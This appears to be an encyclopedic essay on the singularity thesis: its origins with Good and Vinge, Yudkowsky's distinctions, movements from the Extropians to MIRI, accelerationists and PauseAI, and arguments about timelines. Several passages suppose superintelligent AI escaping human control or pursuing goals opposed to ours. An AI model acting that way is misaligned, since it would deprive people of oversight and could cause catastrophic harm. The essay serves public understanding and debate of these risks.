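# The singularity thesis: the claimed path from human-level AI to superintelligence and a transformed world

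## What the singularity thesis claims

The singularity thesis is the view that people will build machines as capable as themselves, that machines will then far surpass human ability, and that science, the economy and human life will change radically as a result. The name comes from the "technological singularity", a predicted point at which machine-driven change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and some people derided it. It has since entered mainstream AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, put a workshop on self-improving AI on its 2026 programme. AI researchers remain divided, however, over whether the runaway improvement central to the thesis is possible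 at all.

A person can accept part of the thesis and reject the rest, so it helps to split it into five claims.

1. People will soon build human-level AI. This is a forecast with a date attached, and it concerns only machines that match us.
2. Machines will then go far beyond human ability. The addition here is that human ability sits nowhere near the top of what a mind can do.
3. AI that improves AI will get them there fast. This supplies a mechanism, and with the mechanism a speed: perhaps years or months where one might have expected generations.
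4. Science and the economy will change rapidly as a result. The prediction now leaves the computer and enters laboratories, factories and markets, where experiments take time and people may decline to use what the machines offer.
5. The outcome will be good. Everything before this could come true and still end in disaster.

### The basic terms

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Machine abilities do not improve evenly. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes current models as having a "jagged" profile, strong in reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge but poor at storing long-term memories. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same system is human-level because one judges it by its strongest abilities and the other by its weakest.

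Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains. Some authors use a stricter definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. A machine could outperform every living physicist individually but still achieve less than a national laboratory with thousands of staff, in which case it would not meet the stricter definition.

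Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. One version is a program editing its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states explicitly that the loop can equally run through a whole research operation made up of people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres. In either case, the gains from one round must add to the capacity for the next. A company whose AI writes more and more of its code meets that condition only if the code leads to models that are better at research.

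Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. The broadest use covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology there has ever been, such as lathes that cut the parts for better lathes. A much narrower use covers only a technology that has fully automated the work of improving itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term to loops that explode, loops that only multiply the speed of progress, and loops that soon fizzle out. In that usage, saying that recursive self-improvement is under way does not imply any particular outcome.

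Self-improvement can be weak or strong. In the weak form, a system gets better at its tasks while its method of improvement stays fixed. In the strong form, it gets better at improving itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) take this distinction from earlier work by Roman Yampolskiy and judge, in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form. Their survey covers AI systems that modify themselves, so it does not settle the question for a laboratory where staff and AI agents improve the next model together.

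An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Definitions of this term also vary in strictness. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time, which most believers in the thesis do not literally expect. The entry on the forum LessWrong is closer to what most people mean. It describes each AI building a more intelligent successor until the process reaches some limit, which its writers conjecture is much higher than human intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a less dramatic case, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even though nobody adds researchers or training hardware from outside. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software from one that also needs better chip technology,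 and from one that needs better chip production as well.

Zhang and colleagues describe recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process, and the singularity as the end state. But Genewein and colleagues observe that people now commonly use "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid AI take-off, even if the growth has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

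### Good's machine and Vinge's window

The British statistician I. J. Good had the central idea by 1959. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he reasoned that a good enough machine could start designing a better one. An "explosion" would then follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He returned to the idea at length in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. That essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

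Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he concluded that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

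The missed date does not undermine Good's reasoning, but the reasoning has a gap. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it need not. A machine with an ability of 100 might design a successor at 110, which designs one at 115, which designs one at 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good said, but none ever passes 120. Cunningham and colleagues make the more general objection that machines can design machines without setting off an explosion if ideas become harder to find or some necessary input runs short. The philosopher David Chalmers later restated Good's argument with explicit premises.

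Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its popular name. His list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, records a 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first on the subject. The work people still cite is *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In it, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He knew that enthusiasts had been promising such things for decades, always thirty years off, so he gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which leaves about four years.

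Vinge listed four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that do so together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend on computer hardware, and his confidence in the date came mostly from its steady improvement. He explained how fast change would then come by comparing humans with animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would outpace us roughly as we outpace animals.

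From this Vinge drew the claim that made the essay famous, that the singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt it first. When they tried to extrapolate technology honestly, they reached a point beyond which they could not see, and that point kept getting closer to the present. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary progress going very fast. Vinge considered the superhuman mind essential to the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

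Vinge acknowledged that he could be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people suppose, he wrote, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion, and hardware progress would level off before a singularity occurred. In 2007 he gave a talk on what happens if there is no singularity.

### Three ideas that share one word

By 2007, people were using "singularity" for at least three different ideas. That year, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished them in a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports his work. He gave each idea a modest version and a strong one.

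The accelerating change argument is based on the history of technology. Inventions help people make further inventions, so change speeds up, and anyone who judges the next fifty years by the last fifty will expect too little change. In the strong version, technology follows smooth, usually exponential curves, and forecasters can use them to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate.

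The event horizon is Vinge's idea that a world with beings more intelligent than humans, who have been the most intelligent on the planet for a hundred thousand years, will differ in kind from ours. In its strong version, nobody can predict anything about that world, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky gave the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you can predict only if you play at its level. But the same example shows that the strong version goes too far, since a weak player who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict with great confidence that it will win. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), including Vinge and Yudkowsky, were already debating on the Extropians email list whether people could understand superhuman minds.

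The intelligence explosion is the feedback loop Good described, in which intelligence produces technology that improves intelligence. The strong version claims that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process, which need not be smooth, reaches superintelligence before it meets a physical limit.

Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions support one another while the strong versions tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more computing power for the same money, to 2099. Genewein and colleagues put the historical rate at about 1.5 times per year, so she would predict roughly seven trillion times as much computing per dollar as in 2026. She expects human-level AI somewhere along the way and sees no reason for the trend to change when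 it arrives. She fully accepts accelerating change. But she rejects the event horizon, because she makes confident predictions about a world full of minds superior to hers, and the intelligence explosion, because she thinks those minds will improve computers at the same pace as human engineers did. Her view may be wrong, but it is consistent, and she could not add the other two strong versions to it without contradicting herself.

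Yudkowsky was not neutral, as he listed himself among the advocates of the intelligence explosion. He also credited Vinge with coining the word "singularity", though Vinge's own essay quotes von Neumann using it. But his division holds up well and helps in interpreting current statements. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, he described one continuing exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is accelerating change rather than Good's intelligence explosion.

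### Which claims stand on their own

Superintelligence might arrive without an explosion. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to it from human-level AI: making existing systems larger, finding new kinds of system, joining many AI agents into collectives, and recursive improvement. Only the last is Good's loop, and the routes can run at the same time. If the other three were enough, machines could surpass us over decades, at a pace still set by human researchers. In *The Singularity* (2012), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher placed the possible positions on a scale from "no AI" to a full explosion, with superintelligence without an explosion as a separate position. He put the chance of AI with greater than human intelligence at about 75 per cent and declined to estimate the chance of an explosion. He thought the practical consequences of the two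 might differ little except in severity.

Danaher left out dates, arguing that a probable and momentous event deserves thought whether it is ten or a thousand years away. Most of the thesis does not depend on the singularity coming soon, though the timing matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do this year.

The explosion depends less on human-level AI than the numbering suggests. Machines must be good at AI research to run the loop, but they need not be good at law, nursing or comedy. An explosion could therefore in principle begin before any machine matched people in every field, and human-level AI would then be a result of it. However, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly reach superintelligence does depend on superintelligence being possible.

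Economic transformation can happen without these developments, or fail to follow from them. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as doing well on benchmarks of AI research, from the broad capabilities that most of the economy would pay for. Progress in narrow capabilities could accelerate sharply while the rest of the world changes little. Genewein and colleagues argue that if the cost of running today's AI systems keeps falling, large-scale automation of mental work would follow even if the best systems stopped improving. They also allow that human-level AI may be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and slow enough for societies to adapt.

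The claim that the outcome will be good is the most independent of the five claims. Good recognized this in his 1959 lecture, where he wrote that the intelligence explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Vinge thought both extinction and a golden age were possible, and was not sure that our notions of good and evil would still fit. Danaher treated the friendliness of the machines as a separate thesis with its own arguments, and thought it more likely than not that a highly competent AI would have goals opposed to ours. The people who most fear superintelligence tend to agree with its enthusiasts about how powerful it would be, but disagree with them about what goals it would have and whether anyone could change those goals.

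## The movements that act on the thesis

Several of the people who now campaign to stop superintelligence once shared mailing lists and conference stages with several who want it sooner. They have fallen out over what such machines would do to us and who should control them, and much less over whether they will be built.

### The Extropians and the first singularitarians

The Extropians were a group of technology enthusiasts, led from California by the philosopher Max More, who wanted to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human brain. More had written a set of principles for them by August 1992. In that version, which the Lifeboat Foundation later reposted, he sought "more intelligence, wisdom, and personal power" and an unlimited lifespan. A cover story in The Observer (1995) described the group's T-shirts, greeting ("Upward and Outward!"), special handshake and habit of taking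 new names, as More, originally Max O'Connor, had done.

More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, asked for endless expansion, constant self-improvement, optimism that leads to action, and the use of technology to overcome natural limits. He added "spontaneous order", the idea that free markets and voluntary cooperation work better than central planning. He discussed the singularity only briefly, writing that accelerating change was leading, "in the eyes of some of us", to a time so different from the present that nobody could foresee life beyond it. He listed AI alongside genetic engineering, links between brains and computers, and migration into space. The Extropians mostly expected to become superhuman themselves, by altering their bodies and minds and finally merging with machines. They wanted support for research and freedom from the state, which they did not trust to decide which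 experiments people could perform on themselves.

An Extropian known as Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in a singularity. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, announced a mailing list for singularitarians and said he would approve each subscriber himself. The following January, Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, redefined a singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Singularitarians also had to treat the singularity as a natural event that technology would bring about, whatever religious meaning they privately gave it. They had to want it for everybody, so someone who hoped to be the first person uploaded into a computer and leave the rest of humanity behind did not qualify.

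Beyond that, Yudkowsky let people believe what they liked. One singularitarian might expect only economic growth fast enough to end poverty, while another might expect machines to turn the whole planet into computers. He thought both should still allocate their efforts in about the same way. He also left open whether the singularity would involve positive feedback, so a person could join without accepting Good's intelligence explosion.

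Yudkowsky hoped for what he called the Apotheosis, endless growth in mind and life for every human being. He admitted that it might be unattainable, because superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of us, in which case they would break us up for our atoms. In his 2001 revision of the text, he recalled once being sure that a superintelligent being would also be super-ethical. He still thought this was probably true, but no longer knew whether such ethics would resemble human kindness at all.

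*The Plan to Singularity*, his strategy document from the same period, set 2010 as the target date and explained why 2005 would be better. It also held that building AI would be easier than enhancing human intelligence. This was a departure from the Extropians, because the superhuman minds would now be machines, and their designers would have to decide what goals to give them.

### The institute that turned against its purpose

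In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's own history, the original goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". MIRI says Yudkowsky changed his mind between 2000 and 2003, when he realized that someone would have to work out how to give such an AI goals that fit humane values, which researchers now call the alignment problem.

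For its first six years, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worried about safety but still meant to build a self-improving AI itself. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the institute's declared purpose on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI that would be good for people and remain so.

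The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) became more pessimistic over time. It spent 2013 to 2018 on the mathematics of alignment, and by 2017 its leaders had begun to fear that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon. In 2020 they concluded that neither their own research nor anyone else's was likely to succeed in time. After ChatGPT led ordinary people to discuss extinction in 2023, they shifted much of their effort to talking to politicians and the public. MIRI now writes that its efforts have failed, that human extinction is the default outcome, and that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone solves alignment. It still believes, as it did in 2000, that people can build machines far more capable than themselves.

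### The Summits and Singularity University

The institute also gave the thesis its main public forum, the annual Singularity Summits. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute founded them in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. About 25 people a year spoke on AI, brain-computer interfaces, regenerative medicine and related subjects.

The first Summit took place at Stanford on 13 May 2006. In the press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) posted as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be taken for a person, and that by the 2040s our civilization would be billions of times more intelligent. The organizers also invited people who were not believers, including the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who spoke by video link, and the cognitive scientist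 Douglas Hofstadter, who asked how likely it was that a network of superminds would eclipse us. Kurzweil's topic included how humans would stay in charge, and Yudkowsky's was how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit.

At the 2009 Summit, Thiel and Yudkowsky were asked on a panel when they had first wanted to change the world. The New Atlantis's report from the event says both spoke of saving it. Thiel said that once he found out about the singularity, it was natural for him to get on board.

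Kurzweil had meanwhile helped to found Singularity University. NASA (2009) announced that it would open that June at the agency's Ames research centre in California, with a nine-week graduate programme and a three-day course for chief executives. The subjects ranged from biotechnology to finance, with AI grouped with robotics and cognitive computing. NASA named the centre's director among the founders but later clarified that he had only hosted the founding conference and given advice. Singularity University says it took its name from Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and wanted to prepare leaders for exponential technological change.

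In December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Summit, the Singularity Institute's brand and the singularity.org address. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, said that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, and that money from the sale would help pay for mathematicians and computer scientists. The sale roughly followed the distinction Yudkowsky had drawn in his 2007 post between accelerating change and the intelligence explosion, since the name went to the university, which taught accelerating change to executives, while the institute kept working on self-improving AI.

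### How the thesis entered companies

DeepMind, a London company now owned by Google, came partly out of the Summits. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, records that its co-founder Demis Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and won his backing there. Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco. In an account republished by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, he starts to describe approaches to building something and stalls before saying "AGI", which was an embarrassing goal for a serious researcher in 2010.

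The LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, reports that Thiel was comfortable investing in the company in 2010 partly because the position was so contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he found it too expensive and too mainstream. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become concerned about AI risk, invested in two later rounds and ended up with about one per cent. DeepMind was short of money and sold itself to Google in 2014.

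Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in December 2015, in part because they did not want Google to control the technology alone. Its 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and stated its mission as making sure AGI benefits all of humanity. In the charter's most unusual clause, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and whether it is close, so if it distrusts its rivals, it never has to act on the promise.

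Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their founding statement, they said that superintelligence was within reach and that the company had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They planned to improve their AI's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to sell nothing until they had built it, so that commercial pressure would not rush them. Their plan is close to the Singularity Institute's original one, but they have far more money to carry it out.

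Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, created Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and put Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, in charge. In a letter that July, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, and that superintelligence was now in sight. He accepted nearly the whole thesis but disagreed with competitors about who should control superintelligence. He contrasted Meta with companies that wanted to direct it centrally and automate all valuable work, and said Meta would give each person a superintelligence to use for their own goals. He also acknowledged new safety risks and said Meta would be careful about which models it released openly.

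### The accelerationists

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began on Twitter. *Tech Strikes Back*, in *The New Atlantis*, reports that a user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022 and that several of his peers had no idea what he was talking about. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

The founders set out their reasoning that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from a hypothesis in physics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture energy and use it up. In their view, life is one such arrangement, and intelligence helps living things find more energy. They describe companies and states as larger organisms made of many minds, and capitalism, which moves resources to the useful ones, as a form of intelligence. They argue that no government understands this system well enough to steer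 it, and that attempts to do so reduce the variety from which it learns. They conclude that people should help it run faster, towards what they call the "technocapital singularity".

The founders do not derive anything about markets from the physics, and a tendency in nature is not by itself a reason to help it along. One reader replied with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back.

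The e/acc founders declare no particular allegiance to biological life, and some of them call themselves post-humanists. They argue that intelligence will have to move to non-biological forms to reach the stars, and that wanting to keep the human form for ever is as parochial as placing the Earth at the centre of the universe. For them a good future is one with more intelligence in it, and it is much less clear that humans would be there than in Yudkowsky's Apotheosis, which was for every human being.

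Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave accelerationism money and a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. His argument about markets resembles e/acc's. He calls the market economy "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence" and cites the economist Friedrich Hayek on why no central authority can know enough to replace it. The Extropians made the same case about prices in the 1990s.

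Andreessen also wrote that we are poised for an "intelligence takeoff". Fortune (2023) reported his earlier estimate that AGI could raise American economic growth from 2.1 to 100 per cent a year. An economy growing at that rate would be about a thousand times larger after ten years. If AI could do that, delaying it looks very harmful, and Andreessen concluded that slowing AI will lead to deaths and that preventing an AI that would have saved lives is "a form of murder". In a second article, Fortune (2023) accused him of attacking straw men and asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. MIRI's present demand, taken literally, would cover both. But the article's other question, about the lives that AI might end, has more force. Andreessen can consider only the harm from delay because he assumes that the outcome will be good.

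His firm still promotes the essay. On 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast in which the two founders defend it. Thiel has moved even further from his former allies. Gizmodo reports that in a September 2025 lecture he described this century's Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, with whom he had founded the Summits.

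### Those who want a slowdown or a ban

The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. Its members want an international treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI organizes volunteers and street protests, which the older institutes never did.

The broadest appeal came in October 2025 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly backs it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's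 former strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the total later passed 71,000.

The Statement's wording helps to explain the range of people who signed it. It gives no procedure for deciding when scientists agree or when the public has consented, so people can sign it whether they hope for a pause of a few years or expect a permanent ban. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the Statement, argued in its press release that AI tools could help solve our most pressing problems, and objected only to the race to superintelligence.

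Common Dreams, a progressive news site that sides with the campaigners, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress in September 2026. The bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. In November people marched in London against extinction by AI.

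Calls for restraint also came from inside the companies. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up. He attributed recent advances mainly to recursive self-improvement and proposed that laboratories bring in independent evaluators, an idea Altman supported.

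ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a review of Anthropic's internal data by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. After examining the data from mid-August to late October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also judged that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic was preparing at the time for what might be the largest stock-market flotation ever. The acceleration shows how little a chief executive's call for restraint binds his own company, but it doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere. He asked the whole industry to slow down, and a company that slows alone may fall behind. Anthropic had also invited METR in and let it publish an unflattering conclusion, though it removed most of the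 evidence that METR found most informative.

Wang's warning in November 2026 has the same weakness. Wang, who was in charge of building superintelligence at Meta, wrote on X that it was arriving, that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human ability, and that people might lose control of them. He rejected any "handover" of society to AI and asked the industry to reconsider its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. Fithian himself proposed stopping the training of new frontier models at once and negotiating with China to make the halt international.

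The usual argument against a pause is that if the United States stops, China will develop superintelligence first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up called Neolithic, answered that extinction would affect China too and that its government is also concerned. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks cooperation is pointless, since both countries have a reason to want a treaty, but it does not show that they could verify compliance with one.

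Some critics of AI companies reject the thesis altogether. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in response to Wang that there is no risk of superintelligence arriving, and that the danger comes from the "technofascists" who control the software. She shares PauseAI's distrust of the AI companies, but a ban on superintelligence would not address her complaint.

### What the public wants

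The Future of Life Institute released a poll of American adults alongside its Statement. According to a commenter in an online forum thread, *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), only 5 per cent supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development, and 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe.

These numbers need careful reading, partly because the organizers of a campaign published them. The 5 per cent figure does not show that the other 95 per cent want a prohibition, since a person who wants strict safety rules but no ban would also reject the status quo. It is also easy to agree that something dangerous should wait for proof of safety when the question mentions no drawback to waiting, such as a delayed cure or a Chinese lead. Even so, 64 to 5 is a wide enough margin to allow for a lot of bias in the wording. The accelerationists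 have a great deal of money and influence, but this evidence suggests that few voters support them.

### What the programmes share

A person can want a ban simply because they think that machines might far surpass us and that nobody yet knows how to control them, even if they doubt that this will happen soon or involve an intelligence explosion. An accelerationist has to believe more, because the case for hurrying depends on the outcome being good, or at least better than if we waited. Still, the leaders of the two sides mostly describe the same future. Andreessen expects an intelligence takeoff, and Amodei thinks AI is already helping to build its successors. Wang is trying to create superintelligence and MIRI is trying to stop him, but both think it may come soon and could escape human control.

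The table counts a claim only where a group or its leaders have committed themselves to it.

| Group | Claims it accepts | What it demands or sets out to do |
|---|---|---|
| Extropians (1990s) | Intelligence far beyond today's human level; rapid transformation; a good outcome if people work for it. Only some expected a singularity. | Free markets, more research, and freedom to alter one's own body and mind |
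| Singularitarians (2000) | Human-level AI soon; machines far beyond human ability; a good outcome possible. Self-improvement optional. | Create superhuman intelligence, for everyone's benefit |
| MIRI (now) | Machines far beyond human ability, possibly soon. Expects extinction by default. | Stop AI development until someone solves alignment |
| Singularity University | Rapid transformation; a good outcome with well-prepared leaders | Teach leaders about exponential technologies |
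| OpenAI (2018 charter) | Human-level AI, without a date; a good outcome if its builders take care | Build AGI for all of humanity; help a safer project that gets close first |
| Safe Superintelligence | Superintelligence within reach; a good outcome if safety stays ahead | Build a safe superintelligence before selling anything |
| Meta (2025 letter) | Superintelligence in sight; early signs of self-improvement; rapid transformation; a good outcome if individuals hold the power | Give everyone a personal superintelligence |
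| Effective accelerationists | Intelligence far beyond human ability; rapid transformation; a good outcome, though perhaps not a human one | Speed up technology and keep governments from steering it |
| Andreessen | Human-level AI; an intelligence takeoff; rapid transformation; a good outcome | No slowing of AI |
| Signatories of the 2025 Statement | Superintelligence possible enough to prohibit; a bad outcome possible | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
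| PauseAI | Dangerously powerful AI possible soon; a bad outcome possible | A treaty to pause training of the most powerful systems |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence possible; a catastrophic outcome possible | A legal ban, a temporary pause and a new federal agency |
| Amodei (September 2026) | Self-improvement under way; a good outcome only if safety work catches up | A slower pace across the industry, and independent evaluators inside laboratories |
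| Wang (November 2026) | Superintelligence arriving; self-improvement; rapid transformation; a good outcome possible if the industry changes course | More work on safety and "meaningfully different actions", with no promise to slow down |

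## The first claim: human-level AI will be built soon

Someone can be nearly certain that people can build human-level AI and still think it unrealistic to expect it by 2030. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether it is possible, while the movements that act on the singularity thesis mostly care about when it will happen.

### Whether it is possible

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), gave two arguments that people can build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. This is a lower bar than matching skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks. His emulation argument has three premises:

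1. The human brain is a machine, meaning that it consists of parts that interact according to physical laws.
2. We will be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

It follows that there will be AI unless something stops people from using this ability, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build it.

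The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the second premise. He thought that human skill doesn't consist in following explicit rules, so no computer that works by following rules could reproduce it. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't require AI to work that way. Dreyfus himself allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system of another kind, such as a network of simple connected units, and people can build those too. Today's language models are neural networks that learn from examples. Dreyfus may well have been right about the programs he attacked, but that gives us little reason to doubt that AI is possible.

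John Searle's objection is to the third premise. He imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by looking up symbols in a rulebook. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. In the same way, Searle argued, a perfect simulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers thinks Searle is wrong, but replies that even if he is right, we can define intelligence entirely by what a system physically does. Suppose an AI with no inner life designs a vaccine. The vaccine would protect people just as well as if the AI had understood every step. Because the singularity thesis is about what machines will do to science, the economy and human life, it doesn't require them to be conscious. Their consciousness would still matter a great deal to whether a future full of them was good.

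This reply doesn't answer those who believe that consciousness is non-physical and affects the brain. If they are right, a simulation of only the physical parts would get the behaviour wrong. Chalmers has some sympathy for non-physical views of consciousness but sees little evidence for this one, though he doesn't consider the question settled.

His other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight or intelligence, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. An opponent can reasonably answer that evolution got extraordinarily lucky. If evolution had failed on a trillion planets and succeeded on one, everybody who wondered about it would live on that one. Our existence therefore shows that physical processes can produce intelligence, but we can learn little from it about how hard that is.

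Human-level AI can be possible even if it is hard to build, so I. J. Good's successors have a strong case that it is possible. But the arguments give almost no support to the claim that it will be built soon. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries. He personally put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, that is, by 2040.

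### How Kurzweil got 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known argument for particular dates in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The argument rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, his version of the accelerating change argument. Any single method starts slowly, improves quickly and then levels off. As it levels off, engineers have more reason to replace it, as they did when they moved from vacuum tubes to transistors. Kurzweil thinks that the growth curves of successive methods join into one long exponential. He also expects the rate of growth to rise over time, since a successful technology attracts more money.

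He based the 2029 date on an estimate that the brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 computer to match it by around 2020. The computers would also need software, which he thought would come from studying the brain. Because brain scanners were also improving exponentially, he expected researchers to have effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. With both the hardware and the models, he expected computers to pass the Turing test by 2029.

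Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005, an increase he considered large enough to count as a profound break. His projected curve for the growth of computing has no special feature at that date. He estimated human intelligence at 10^26 calculations per second, or 10^16 for each of ten billion people. By the mid-2040s, he expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing and the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which would buy a billion times as much.

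The computing power that a fixed sum buys would have to grow about 2.5-fold per year to rise from 10^16 calculations per second in 2020 to 10^26 in 2045. Genewein and colleagues give a historical rate of 1.5-fold per year, at which the same increase would take about 57 years, until around 2077. The 2045 date therefore depends heavily on Kurzweil being right that the growth rate itself increases.

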